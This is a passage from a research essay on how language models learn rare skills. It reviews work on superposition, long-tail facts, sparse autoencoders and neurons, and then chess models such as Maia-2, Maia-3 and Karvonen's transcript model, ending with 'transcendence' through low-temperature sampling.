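Michaud and colleagues had suggested that skills might depend on one another. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), using nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested each model on these tasks after roughly every 20 billion tokens of training.

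The models learned the tasks in much the same order, even when they came from different families and had different training data. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. The models mostly learned composite tasks after their component tasks. The researchers could predict a composite task's learning curve fairly well from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly (R² of 0.68 to 0.84). The models' orders agreed only when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed accuracy, rather than at a fraction of each model's best score.

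These tasks are far easier than anything a champion does, but the results suggest that frequency alone is a poor guide to whether a model will learn a skill, and that what the skill consists of also matters.

A model still needs varied examples to learn a rare skill made of common parts. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives its own scaling law from quanta and assumes that further passes over the same text create no new rare skills. On that assumption, a champion's 50 recorded games provide 50 games' worth of evidence, however many times the model trains on them.

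### How rare features share space

A model also needs room to represent its features, and it presumably has far more of them than the few thousand activations it often has at each position in the text. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model with 4,096 numbers per position could have only 4,096 features, and a champion's would be unlikely to be among them. Superposition means using more directions than there are dimensions, which makes the directions overlap somewhat.

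Overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is active only occasionally. Two independent features that are each active on one token in 1,000 are both active on one token in a million. The rest of the time, an active feature causes at most a faint false reading of the other, which the network can suppress with a threshold. The overlaps can also be very small. The best arrangement of a large number of directions in m dimensions has overlaps of about 1/√m, which is 0.016 when m is 4,096.

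In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied what happens to rare features, using a toy model adapted from earlier work at Anthropic. The model had to pass 10,240 features of varying frequency through a much narrower layer and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. With weak superposition, the model represented the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest. With strong superposition, it represented essentially all of them, with overlap, and its loss was lower. They also found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined.

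A real model is therefore more likely to represent a rare feature noisily than to leave it out, and the noise shrinks as the model gets wider. More common features still tended to have stronger representations in the toy model. The toy model shows that a network can store a rare feature using little capacity, but it leaves out the layers in which a transformer does most of its computation. To use a champion's idea, a model must also work out from the position when the idea applies, and that may take more capacity than storing it.

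### How often a model must see a fact

Most measurements of rarity concern facts, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in a training set. It's much harder to count the uses of a skill like positional judgement.

In an influential early study, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that even scaled-up models struggled to memorise knowledge that rarely appeared in training, according to *RPDR* (2026). *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) reports that they related models' general knowledge to how often it appeared in the training text, and ran comparisons that involved retraining models and making them larger.

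Later studies found the same pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed an open model, OLMo, through six stages of training and tested its recall of facts in several languages. Each tenfold increase in a fact's frequency raised the probability of correct recall by about the same amount. This relationship appeared early in training and became more pronounced.

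*NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many training documents supported the answer to each question in two standard question sets. The model, nanochat, was more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. Its accuracy also generally rose with frequency when it had a supporting passage to read, which memory alone doesn't obviously explain. Familiarity may help a model read, or questions about obscure things may be harder.

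Larger models still have this problem. In tests of biography writing, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) found that the much larger Llama 3.1 70B made less accurate claims about rare people and things than about common ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that scaling has improved average performance but failures on low-frequency knowledge persist.

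These studies are good evidence that training neglects rare facts, but weaker evidence about rare skills, because most of the facts are arbitrary. Nobody can work out an obscure footballer's birthplace from the birthplaces of famous ones, whereas a model that has learned from ordinary chess games already has much of what it needs to understand a brilliant one. However, a difficult skill may take a great deal of computation, while a fact may take only a few bits to store.

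### What feature dictionaries find

Researchers can also look inside a model for features that represent rare things. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of features from a large set, often called a dictionary, with only a few features active at once. In 2024, Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its language models.

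The researchers then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and checked which had a feature of their own. Whether a concept had one was closely linked to its frequency. Elements that people often mention almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones didn't. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million in use, so its threshold was a little under one in 12 million. By this rule, researchers would need a dictionary with about a billion features in use to find a separate feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens.

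The experiment can't show that Sonnet itself lacks features for rare concepts. The text that Anthropic used for the dictionaries closely resembled Sonnet's own training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The f × d arithmetic also applies to the sparse autoencoder's own loss, because a dictionary entry that is useful once in a billion tokens barely improves the reconstruction.

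The boroughs of London are a clear example of how a dictionary can lack features for things the model has learned. Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, and it could name tens of individual streets in many areas. Yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

One explanation is that the dictionary was still too small. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features that the smallest lacked, although all three described the same model. Another explanation is that a model can specify a rare thing by combining common features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A champion's idea might likewise exist only as a combination, with no single dictionary entry for it.

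Other work on sparse autoencoders supports the first explanation. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an autoencoder that learned no entry for purple underparts in bird photographs because they were too rare. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) introduced specialised autoencoders to capture a chosen domain's rare concepts, which ordinary autoencoders represent poorly. Researchers who already know which concept they want can train a probe for it instead, as they have done with chess.

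Anthropic's dictionaries also contain examples of shared parts. One feature responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to division by zero, array overflows and attempts to add a number to a string. An unusual bug can therefore activate a feature that more common bugs helped to form. When the researchers set this feature to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output that correct code would have given. With one prompt, it rewrote the code without the bug. In this case, at least, recognising a mistake and avoiding it involved closely connected parts of the model.

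### What single neurons add

In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that a model's individual neurons, the hidden units inside its layers, are easier to interpret than the superposition account had led people to expect. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.)

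Cammarata's experiments with image models are more relevant to rare skills. Versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes all had mostly understandable neurons. One neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models develop in the same way, a small one would treat a chess champion's subtle sacrifice like any other sacrifice, and a larger one might distinguish it from ordinary ones. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and language models may not learn chess tactics the way image models learn cars.

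In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is John the Gospel writer. A model can thus use the same neuron for an obscure fact and a famous one, which is another way for rare knowledge to take little extra capacity.

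We can't learn much about rare skills from some of the other neuron results because they rely on average loss. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers raised the loss by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that is an increase of 0.058 nats, more than 100,000 times the amount by which the one-in-a-million skill lowers the loss. The model could have lost that skill and thousands like it without a noticeable effect on the 2.9% figure.

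inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The extra neurons may help larger models make rarer distinctions. To find out, researchers would have to measure the loss on the particular tokens where those distinctions matter.

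## How one chess model represents strong and weak players

Chess lets researchers measure a model at the moments where skill matters. Players on Lichess, a free website that publishes its games, have ratings, so researchers don't have to decide who counts as an expert. Chess engines such as Stockfish can score any move. Many things players look for, such as a fork (one piece attacking two others) or an undefended rook, depend only on where the pieces are, so a short program can label them in millions of positions. Text about medicine or politics rarely has equivalents of these ratings, scores or labels.

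Researchers can therefore choose a chess position that weak players get wrong and strong players get right, and compare what a model represents when it imitates each kind of player.

### Skill in a model of game transcripts

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games, written as strings of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The models were given neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and were trained only to predict the next character. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated roughly 1300. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so it hadn't simply memorised games.

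The model learned to keep track of the board. A linear probe on its activations identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on the same network with random weights. The model also used this information to choose its moves. When Karvonen erased a piece from the activations, without changing the game text, 92% of the model's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, about 41% were.

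The game text didn't include the players' ratings, but the model still learned something about them. Karvonen trained a probe to estimate White's rating from the model's activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on the random network. The difference is modest partly because most of the games came from players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle is rarely far off. A clearer test was to distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the random network. Since the random network had learned nothing, only the 21-point difference is evidence that the model learned a feature for skill.

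To test whether this feature affects play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The difference is a direction in the activations that represents skill. Karvonen then had the model play 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting under each condition, with the skill direction added, subtracted or left alone. Some games began normally and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the larger model's score, with draws counting as half a win.

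| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The second row shows a latent capability. A game that opens with twenty random moves looks like one between terrible players, and Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model played badly from these positions, as expected of a model that predicts what such players would do next. Adding the skill direction raised its score by the equivalent of about 230 rating points, with no further training. The model's weights could already produce the better moves, but the random opening had led it to predict worse ones.

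From the standard position, the same direction added only about 20 points. Karvonen suggests that the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the model's own level, so the model had little unused skill to draw on when imitating stronger players. The model was much better at recognising strong players than at playing like them, even with a direction taken from their games.

### A model with a rating setting

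*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 23 million parameters that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. The model receives the players' ratings as part of its input. It isn't a language model in the usual sense, because it takes in the current position instead of a string of moves, but it has the same training objective as a language model.

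Maia-2 sorts players into 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. An encoder first turns the position into a set of features without using the players' ratings. Two transformer blocks then process those features, with the ratings affecting which ones the model attends to. A final layer turns the result into a score for every possible move. Someone can therefore change only the rating, keeping the position and weights fixed, and see the effect.

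In Tang and colleagues' tests, changing the player's rating changed the move the model predicted in at most 22% of positions. Its predecessor, Maia, was nine separate models, each trained on players at one rating level. The one trained on players rated about 1100 still predicted 45.9% of the moves of players rated above 2000, compared with 53.2% for the one trained on players rated about 1900.

### Two explanations for a weak move

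Suppose Maia-2 leaves a knight hanging when set to a rating of 1100 but saves it when set to 2000. At the lower setting, the model might not represent the threat to the knight. Or it might represent the threat equally well at both settings but act on it only at the higher one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigate which explanation is correct.

The researchers searched the Lichess database for positions in which Maia-2 chose a bad move at its lowest rating settings, switched to the engine's best move at some higher setting, and never switched back. They kept only positions where the move chosen at the lowest setting was a blunder, meaning it reduced the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1.15 million positions.

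The researchers then wrote definitions of 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board. Of these, 128 concern threats on particular squares. One, for example, is true if more enemy pieces attack the player's piece on e5 than friendly pieces defend it. The others include forks, pins, danger to the king and control of open files. In 93.6% of the positions, the strong move dealt with at least one of these concepts that the weak move did not.

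Probes for these concepts did about as well at low ratings as at high ones, which suggests that weak settings don't cause the model to lose knowledge. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each setting, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was about 96% at all 11 settings. For a typical concept, it varied by just over half a percentage point from one setting to another.

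The model also represented the concepts in nearly the same way at each setting. Probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest without retraining, and those trained at the lowest were about 94.5% accurate at the highest.

Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The encoder never receives the ratings, so it produces the same features for a beginner as for a strong player. The transformer blocks add to those features instead of replacing them. So any fact about the board that the encoder computes will usually remain readable at every rating setting unless the later blocks remove it. The probes show that the blocks don't remove it, but a model that received the ratings at the start could have behaved differently.

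An earlier result from Tang and colleagues also complicates the finding. They trained probes on Maia-2 to predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which is closer to judgement than to a fact about one square. When applied to activations after the transformer blocks, these probes became more accurate as the rating setting rose, but probes for simpler properties, such as whether the player had two bishops, did not. So the model seems to represent simple facts equally well at every rating, and to represent who is winning more accurately when it imitates stronger players.

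### Getting strong moves from weak settings

A probe can detect a concept that the model never uses, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to recover the strong moves from the model's activations at weak settings. They retrained only the final layer, which has 8.2% of the parameters, and froze the rest. The target was always the best move, which the model already chose at its top setting. They trained a separate final layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions and tested it on new positions of the same kind.

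They also tried a method that didn't require retraining the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with each concept and amplified those features while the model chose a move. For comparison, they amplified random features. The table shows the share of positions in which the model chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Final layer retrained |
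|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The starting figure of 14.4% is low because the researchers chose positions that the model gets wrong at its lowest setting, but the rise to 82.8% is still striking. At the settings where the model originally went wrong, retraining the final layer reduced blunders from 52.5% of moves to 8.0%.

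To check whether the retraining had taught the final layer something special about weak settings, Jiao and colleagues trained it using only activations from the top setting, then tested it at all the others. It still reached 80.0% at settings below 1200. The final layer's training on the model's imitation of strong players carried over almost unchanged to its imitation of weak ones, which is strong evidence that the two share most of their internal features.

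Amplifying the concept features recovered less, but amplifying the random features recovered almost nothing, so the gain didn't come from just disturbing the model. Probe accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on average, so the model represented the threat about as well as before, even though it acted on the threat more often.

This evidence favours Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress over Kulveit's view that models often emulate the process behind an error. For simple threats, at least, Maia-2 has the information that a weak player overlooks but still predicts the oversight. Jiao and colleagues note that the rating may also affect the model in other ways. Because the final layer is the same at every rating, the original change must happen earlier, in the transformer blocks.

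### Which skills the experiment could detect

The experiment could only find skills that Maia-2 already had, because it used only positions that the model solved at its top setting. If a position depended on a deep idea that the model had never learned, the model would have missed the best move at all 11 settings, and the researchers would have excluded the position. The 82.8% therefore measures how much of the model's own best play is recoverable at weaker settings, not how good that play is.

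The top setting isn't especially strong, either. It covers everyone rated 2000 or higher, and the best human players are rated around 3000 on such a scale. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2000 would score on average about three points in 1,000 games against one rated 3000. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they put the strongest players into a single group, and that the best in the world remain hard to model because their moves are complex and deep.

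Play at the 2000 level was also not rare in Maia-2's training data. About 12% of the 169 million games included at least one player rated 2000 or above. Tang and colleagues limited how many games they took for each pair of rating categories, because games between players of similar ratings vastly outnumber uneven ones. A champion's share of an ordinary collection of games is many thousands of times smaller, so training rewarded Maia-2 far more for learning the skill of its strongest category than it usually rewards a model for learning a champion's skill.

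The 172 concepts are also all static, meaning that a program can check them from the current board without considering future moves. Jiao and colleagues chose them for that reason and say that multi-move planning and long-term judgement would need other measures. Those are plausibly the abilities that distinguish a champion from a good club player. Almost anyone who plays regularly knows that an attacked, undefended knight is in trouble, even if they sometimes fail to notice it.

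A final layer retrained for one concept did well on positions involving that concept, but it did worse than the original layer on positions involving other concepts at every rating band from 1200 upwards. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that the retraining brought out specific knowledge, since a generally stronger player would have improved on the other positions too.

The way positions were selected may explain part of the improvement. A position qualified for a concept only if the best move dealt with that concept. For a concept about an enemy piece on e5, the best move would often be to capture on e5, both in training and in the test. The final layer could therefore improve a good deal by giving a higher score to every move that lands on e5, which would make it worse in other positions. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the layer often still has to choose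 which piece should capture. Testing it on positions where the threat exists but another move is best would help show how much this explains. The objection applies less to the feature experiment, which left the final layer unchanged and produced much smaller gains.

The evidence about common levels of skill is still good. Between ratings of roughly 1100 and 2000, the model appears to use the same representation of threats, forks and pins for strong and weak play. This supports the argument that a model can learn from ordinary games many of the parts a rare skill needs. It doesn't show whether the model ever combines those parts as a champion would.

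### More computation at higher ratings

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) built Maia-3, the successor to Maia-2. It receives the rating at the beginning, so every layer can respond to it. The model learned one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and it represents any actual rating as a point on the straight line between them.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines where in its network a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 computes a move. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which move information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's score for a particular move. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect, to get a typical depth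 for the computation behind that move.

As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this depth increased at every step. It increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. These figures come from positions where the fork was the model's first choice at every rating, so the network was computing the same move somewhat differently.

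One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. Litman suggests it might detect pieces that can be forked. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at the highest rating as at the lowest, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them appears to follow the knight's movement pattern. The model thus uses some of the same parts for strong and weak play, but strong play also relies on later parts that weak play uses only a little.

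This fits Maia-2's results fairly well. A model can represent the same facts about the board at every rating, while the rating affects how much further computation it does with them. This also gives some support to Kulveit's view, because the model doesn't imitate a weak player simply by imitating a strong one and adding a mistake at the end.

The model shows little sign of special machinery for very strong players, though knight forks may be too simple to need it. About 63% of the change in depth for knight forks occurred below a rating of 1200, and only 11% above 2000. Litman also tested positions from chess puzzles, comparing the solution with the model's best other move. For sacrifices, which people often associate with brilliant play, the solution's depth increased no more than the other move's. The increase was also no larger for puzzles that needed a longer sequence of moves than for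 shorter ones.

### Players at the top and bottom of the scale

How well a model predicts rare players' moves is the most direct test of whether it has learned from them. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared three recent models on 28,000 positions from Lichess blitz games, with 4,000 from each of seven rating bands. The games were played in September 2026, after every model's training data ended. Marcus built one of the models, Chessbook-1. The others are Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, which is by far the largest at 5.6 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model's first choice matched the human's move in four of the bands.

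| Players' rating | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–1000 | 46.9% | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| 1400–1800 | 54.9% | 55.5% | 55.3% |
| 2200–2400 | 61.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| 2600 and above | 63.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |

All three models predicted the strongest players best and the weakest worst, the reverse of what one would expect if rarity were the main obstacle. This doesn't mean that the models play like people rated 2600. Strong players are easier to predict because they usually find one of the few good moves, while weak players go wrong in many different ways. Even the moves of Stockfish, which isn't designed to imitate people, matched those of players rated above 2000 more often than those of players rated below 1600 in Tang and colleagues' tests (44.6% against 36.9% at the deepest of three search settings).

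As with Carlsen's games, a model can score well on top players' games by predicting moves that a club player would have made. A more revealing test would use only moves that players rated above 2600 find and players rated 2000 usually miss.

Better models seem to improve most at predicting strong players. Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves on a standard test set, against 52.0% for Maia-2, and that its advantage over earlier models grew with the players' rating. Size was only part of the reason, since a version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters, less than a quarter of Maia-2's number, still reached 55.4%. Maia-3's network treats each square of the board as a token. Unlike Maia-2, it also takes the previous seven positions as input. Monroe and colleagues resampled the training games to give all skill levels equal weight, so this too is evidence about skill levels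 that were common in the training data.

A model can predict moves well without playing at the right strength. Marcus's example is a model that puts 95% probability on the right move and 5% on a strange blunder. It would look excellent as a predictor but would blunder twice in a typical 40-move game. By Marcus's account, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, and Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both low and high ratings. Marcus scores the models from 0 to 100 on how well they match human strength, giving 81 to Chessbook-1, 56 to Maia-3 and 48 to Allie 2.0. Marcus devised both the scale and one of the models, so there is reason for some caution about the exact scores.

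Maia-3 may play too well when imitating the weakest players because those players make different mistakes from one another, so a model that favours the most popular moves avoids many of them. A model trained only on weak players' games might outplay them for the same reason.

Calculation seems to matter more among the strongest players. *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search* (2025) describes an earlier version of Allie, which learned only from human games. It could also search, trying possible continuations and judging the resulting positions with a learned estimate of who was winning. It searched longer where a human would think longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by an average of 49 points, and against opponents at 2500 it played like a fellow grandmaster. Without search, it matched its opponents' strength much less well.

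Search hardly changed how well Allie predicted human moves. Monroe and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.7% without search and 55.9% with it. Prediction accuracy, the measure researchers use most, therefore barely reflected a change that greatly affected playing strength. The result also suggests that Allie had learned enough about judging positions from human games to support grandmaster play, but could not look far enough ahead in a single pass through the network.

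## Whether a model of many authors can outperform each of them

If Maia-3 plays too well at low ratings because it favours popular moves, a model that learns only from weak players could still beat all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this can happen and tested it on chess.

They use "transcendence" for a model that scores higher than every author in its training data. In their set-up, k authors respond to the same kinds of input, such as chess positions, and each training example comes from an author picked at random. A reward function scores every response, and R(f) is the average reward of a predictor f on a set of test inputs. A trained model f̂ transcends its authors f₁ to f_k if

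R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

To outperform each of its authors, a model has to beat the best one. To isolate what imitation can do, Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly.

### Why plain imitation isn't enough

Sampling at temperature 1 means choosing each option with the probability the model gives it. By the averaging argument, a perfect imitator sampled this way earns the average of its authors' rewards, which can't be higher than the best author's. This limit still holds if some authors have a larger fixed share of the data. But Zhang and colleagues note that the argument doesn't apply if an author's share varies with the input, for example if lawyers write most of the text about law.

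### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature makes the likely options likelier. If a model gives option i a probability of pᵢ, sampling at temperature τ picks it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so an option that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As the temperature approaches 0, the model picks its most probable option nearly every time. A perfect imitator's probabilities are the average of its authors', so this is the option with the most combined support among them. Low-temperature sampling therefore works like a vote in which the most popular option wins, even without a majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best author at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when this vote beats the best author.

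Suppose that five players meet the same position many times. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite mistake, and no two players have the same favourite. A model of all five gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 12%. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, as each player does, but at a temperature close to 0 it plays that move almost every time.

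Each of these players prefers a mistake to the best move, so a model of any one of them would always play the mistake at low temperature. The model of all five plays the best move only because it's the one move they have in common. If they all favoured the same mistake, it would have a probability of 60%, and the model would always play it.

If the five players voted once and broke ties at random, they would choose the best move about 71% of the time, because sometimes only one of them, or none, would find it. The model does better because it has learned from many games how often each player chooses each move, which is like adding up the ballots from thousands of votes.

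### Chess models trained on weak players

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on the text of Lichess games from 2023, without the players' ratings. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, one on games by players rated up to 1300, and one up to 1500. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

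At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A player rated 1500 would expect to score about 95% against one rated 1000. These two models outperformed their sources only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform its sources at any temperature.

These ratings are somewhat indirect, because the researchers first rated the Stockfish levels in games against Maia bots on Lichess. But errors in that step probably can't explain a gain of 500 points. An earlier example also inspired the work. Zhang and Malach (2024) report in *Transcendence*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that the original Maia trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 plays at around 1500.

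Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played at a temperature of 0.001 by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. For each move, they sampled 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at temperature 1. It was still far from a brilliant player, but it made fewer of the blunders that lose weak players their games.

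Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing because its sources' mistakes were less diverse. They think of someone rated 1000 as playing like someone rated 1500 with random errors added, but they don't think that players rated 1500 and 2000 differ in the same way. On this view, weak players often know the right idea but slip in different ways, whereas average players share gaps in their understanding.

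In support of this, the researchers measured how varied people's moves were in positions that had occurred at least about a hundred times. Variety fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. This is fairly weak evidence, because the measure covers mostly openings and endgames, and because moves can vary when a position has several good options, not only when players make independent mistakes.

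Another explanation is that this kind of model could not play above about 1500. All three models reached about that level, whichever games they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues built on Karvonen's code, and Karvonen's model of the same size seemed to play below the average rating of the players in its training games. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

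None of the three models learned from players rated above 1500, which is about average by Zhang and Malach's account, so the experiment doesn't show whether transcendence fails when a model learns from really good players. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a Programmable Mutter newsletter essay about the paper, takes the result to mean that it does.

### How much of a vote there really is

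The comparison with voting fits a real game only loosely, because after about 16 moves most positions in the data have occurred only once, so only one person has "voted" on each. The model has to use what people did in similar positions, which depends on the shared features from the previous section. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that their model can do this is a map of its activations, in which positions with similar winning chances often lie close together.

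The models also write moves one character at a time, so the vote is on each character rather than on the whole move. Suppose the best move is a queen move with 40% support and the five mistakes are all knight moves with 12% each. The most popular first character is then "N", for knight, with 60%, so the model makes a mistake even though the queen move is the most popular single move. The same problem could affect any language model that chooses its most probable token at each step.

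Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, identify a limit on how far recorded mistakes can cancel out over a long sequence. They consider an expert who plays well but makes random errors, and ask how much data a learner needs to match an error-free version of that expert. As a rough illustration, a player who errs on 10% of moves gets through 40 moves without an error about 1.5% of the time, and through 100 moves about once in 38,000 attempts. The recorded games therefore contain very few of the positions that an error-free player would reach late in a long game. In the worst case, the data needed grows exponentially with sequence length.

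The growth is much slower if the learner can play for itself and ask the same error-prone expert what to do in the positions it reaches. Training on a fixed collection of text doesn't allow this. The result is less discouraging for chess than it sounds, because late positions resemble one another and a model can outperform its sources without playing perfectly. It still suggests that voting helps more with a short answer than with a long plan.

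Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models answered better at lower temperatures. Nobody measured how well the people who wrote the training text would have answered, so this shows that lowering the temperature helps, but not that the models outperformed those people.

### Scattered mistakes and shared ones

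In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this way of outperforming one's sources "skill denoising". To test it outside chess, they built a fictional world with about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by some 54,500 facts. They then simulated experts who each knew part of this world and believed falsehoods about the rest. The falsehoods were random, so different experts were usually wrong in different ways. They trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, on what the experts wrote.

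With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's. The arithmetic is the same as for the five chess players. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth, and the other 80 are split among many different falsehoods.

People's real mistakes are often systematic rather than random. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. Choosing its most probable token at each step, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of new problems correctly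 after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rules.

When most of the solutions followed the same false rule, the model usually preferred the false answer, even though the remaining solutions were correct. It did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

Krestnikov also found a small exception to the averaging argument. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would split the probability evenly between the correct solution and the wrong ones. When the errors were random, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. Some denoising therefore happens during training, before the temperature is lowered, presumably because random errors are harder for a real network to learn than for a perfect imitator. Smaller models showed no such preference on the same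 data, and models of every size showed none when the errors followed a consistent false rule.

Votes among finished language models have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three-way debates between language-model agents often ended in a two-to-one split, and the outvoted agent was right in 175 of 686 such cases (25.5%).

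The majority was still more likely to be right in those debates, but the figures show that some members of a group can have the correct answer and be outvoted. We can't use these figures to estimate how often human authors agree on an error, because models trained on much the same text may share more mistakes than people do.

### An outvoted grandmaster

Now suppose 999 club players and one grandmaster consider a position. Of the club players, 600 choose one reasonable-looking move and 399 choose another. The grandmaster chooses a third, which is the best. A perfect imitator of all 1,000 gives that move a probability of 0.1%. The table shows how often a model would play the best move at different temperatures in this example and the five-player one.

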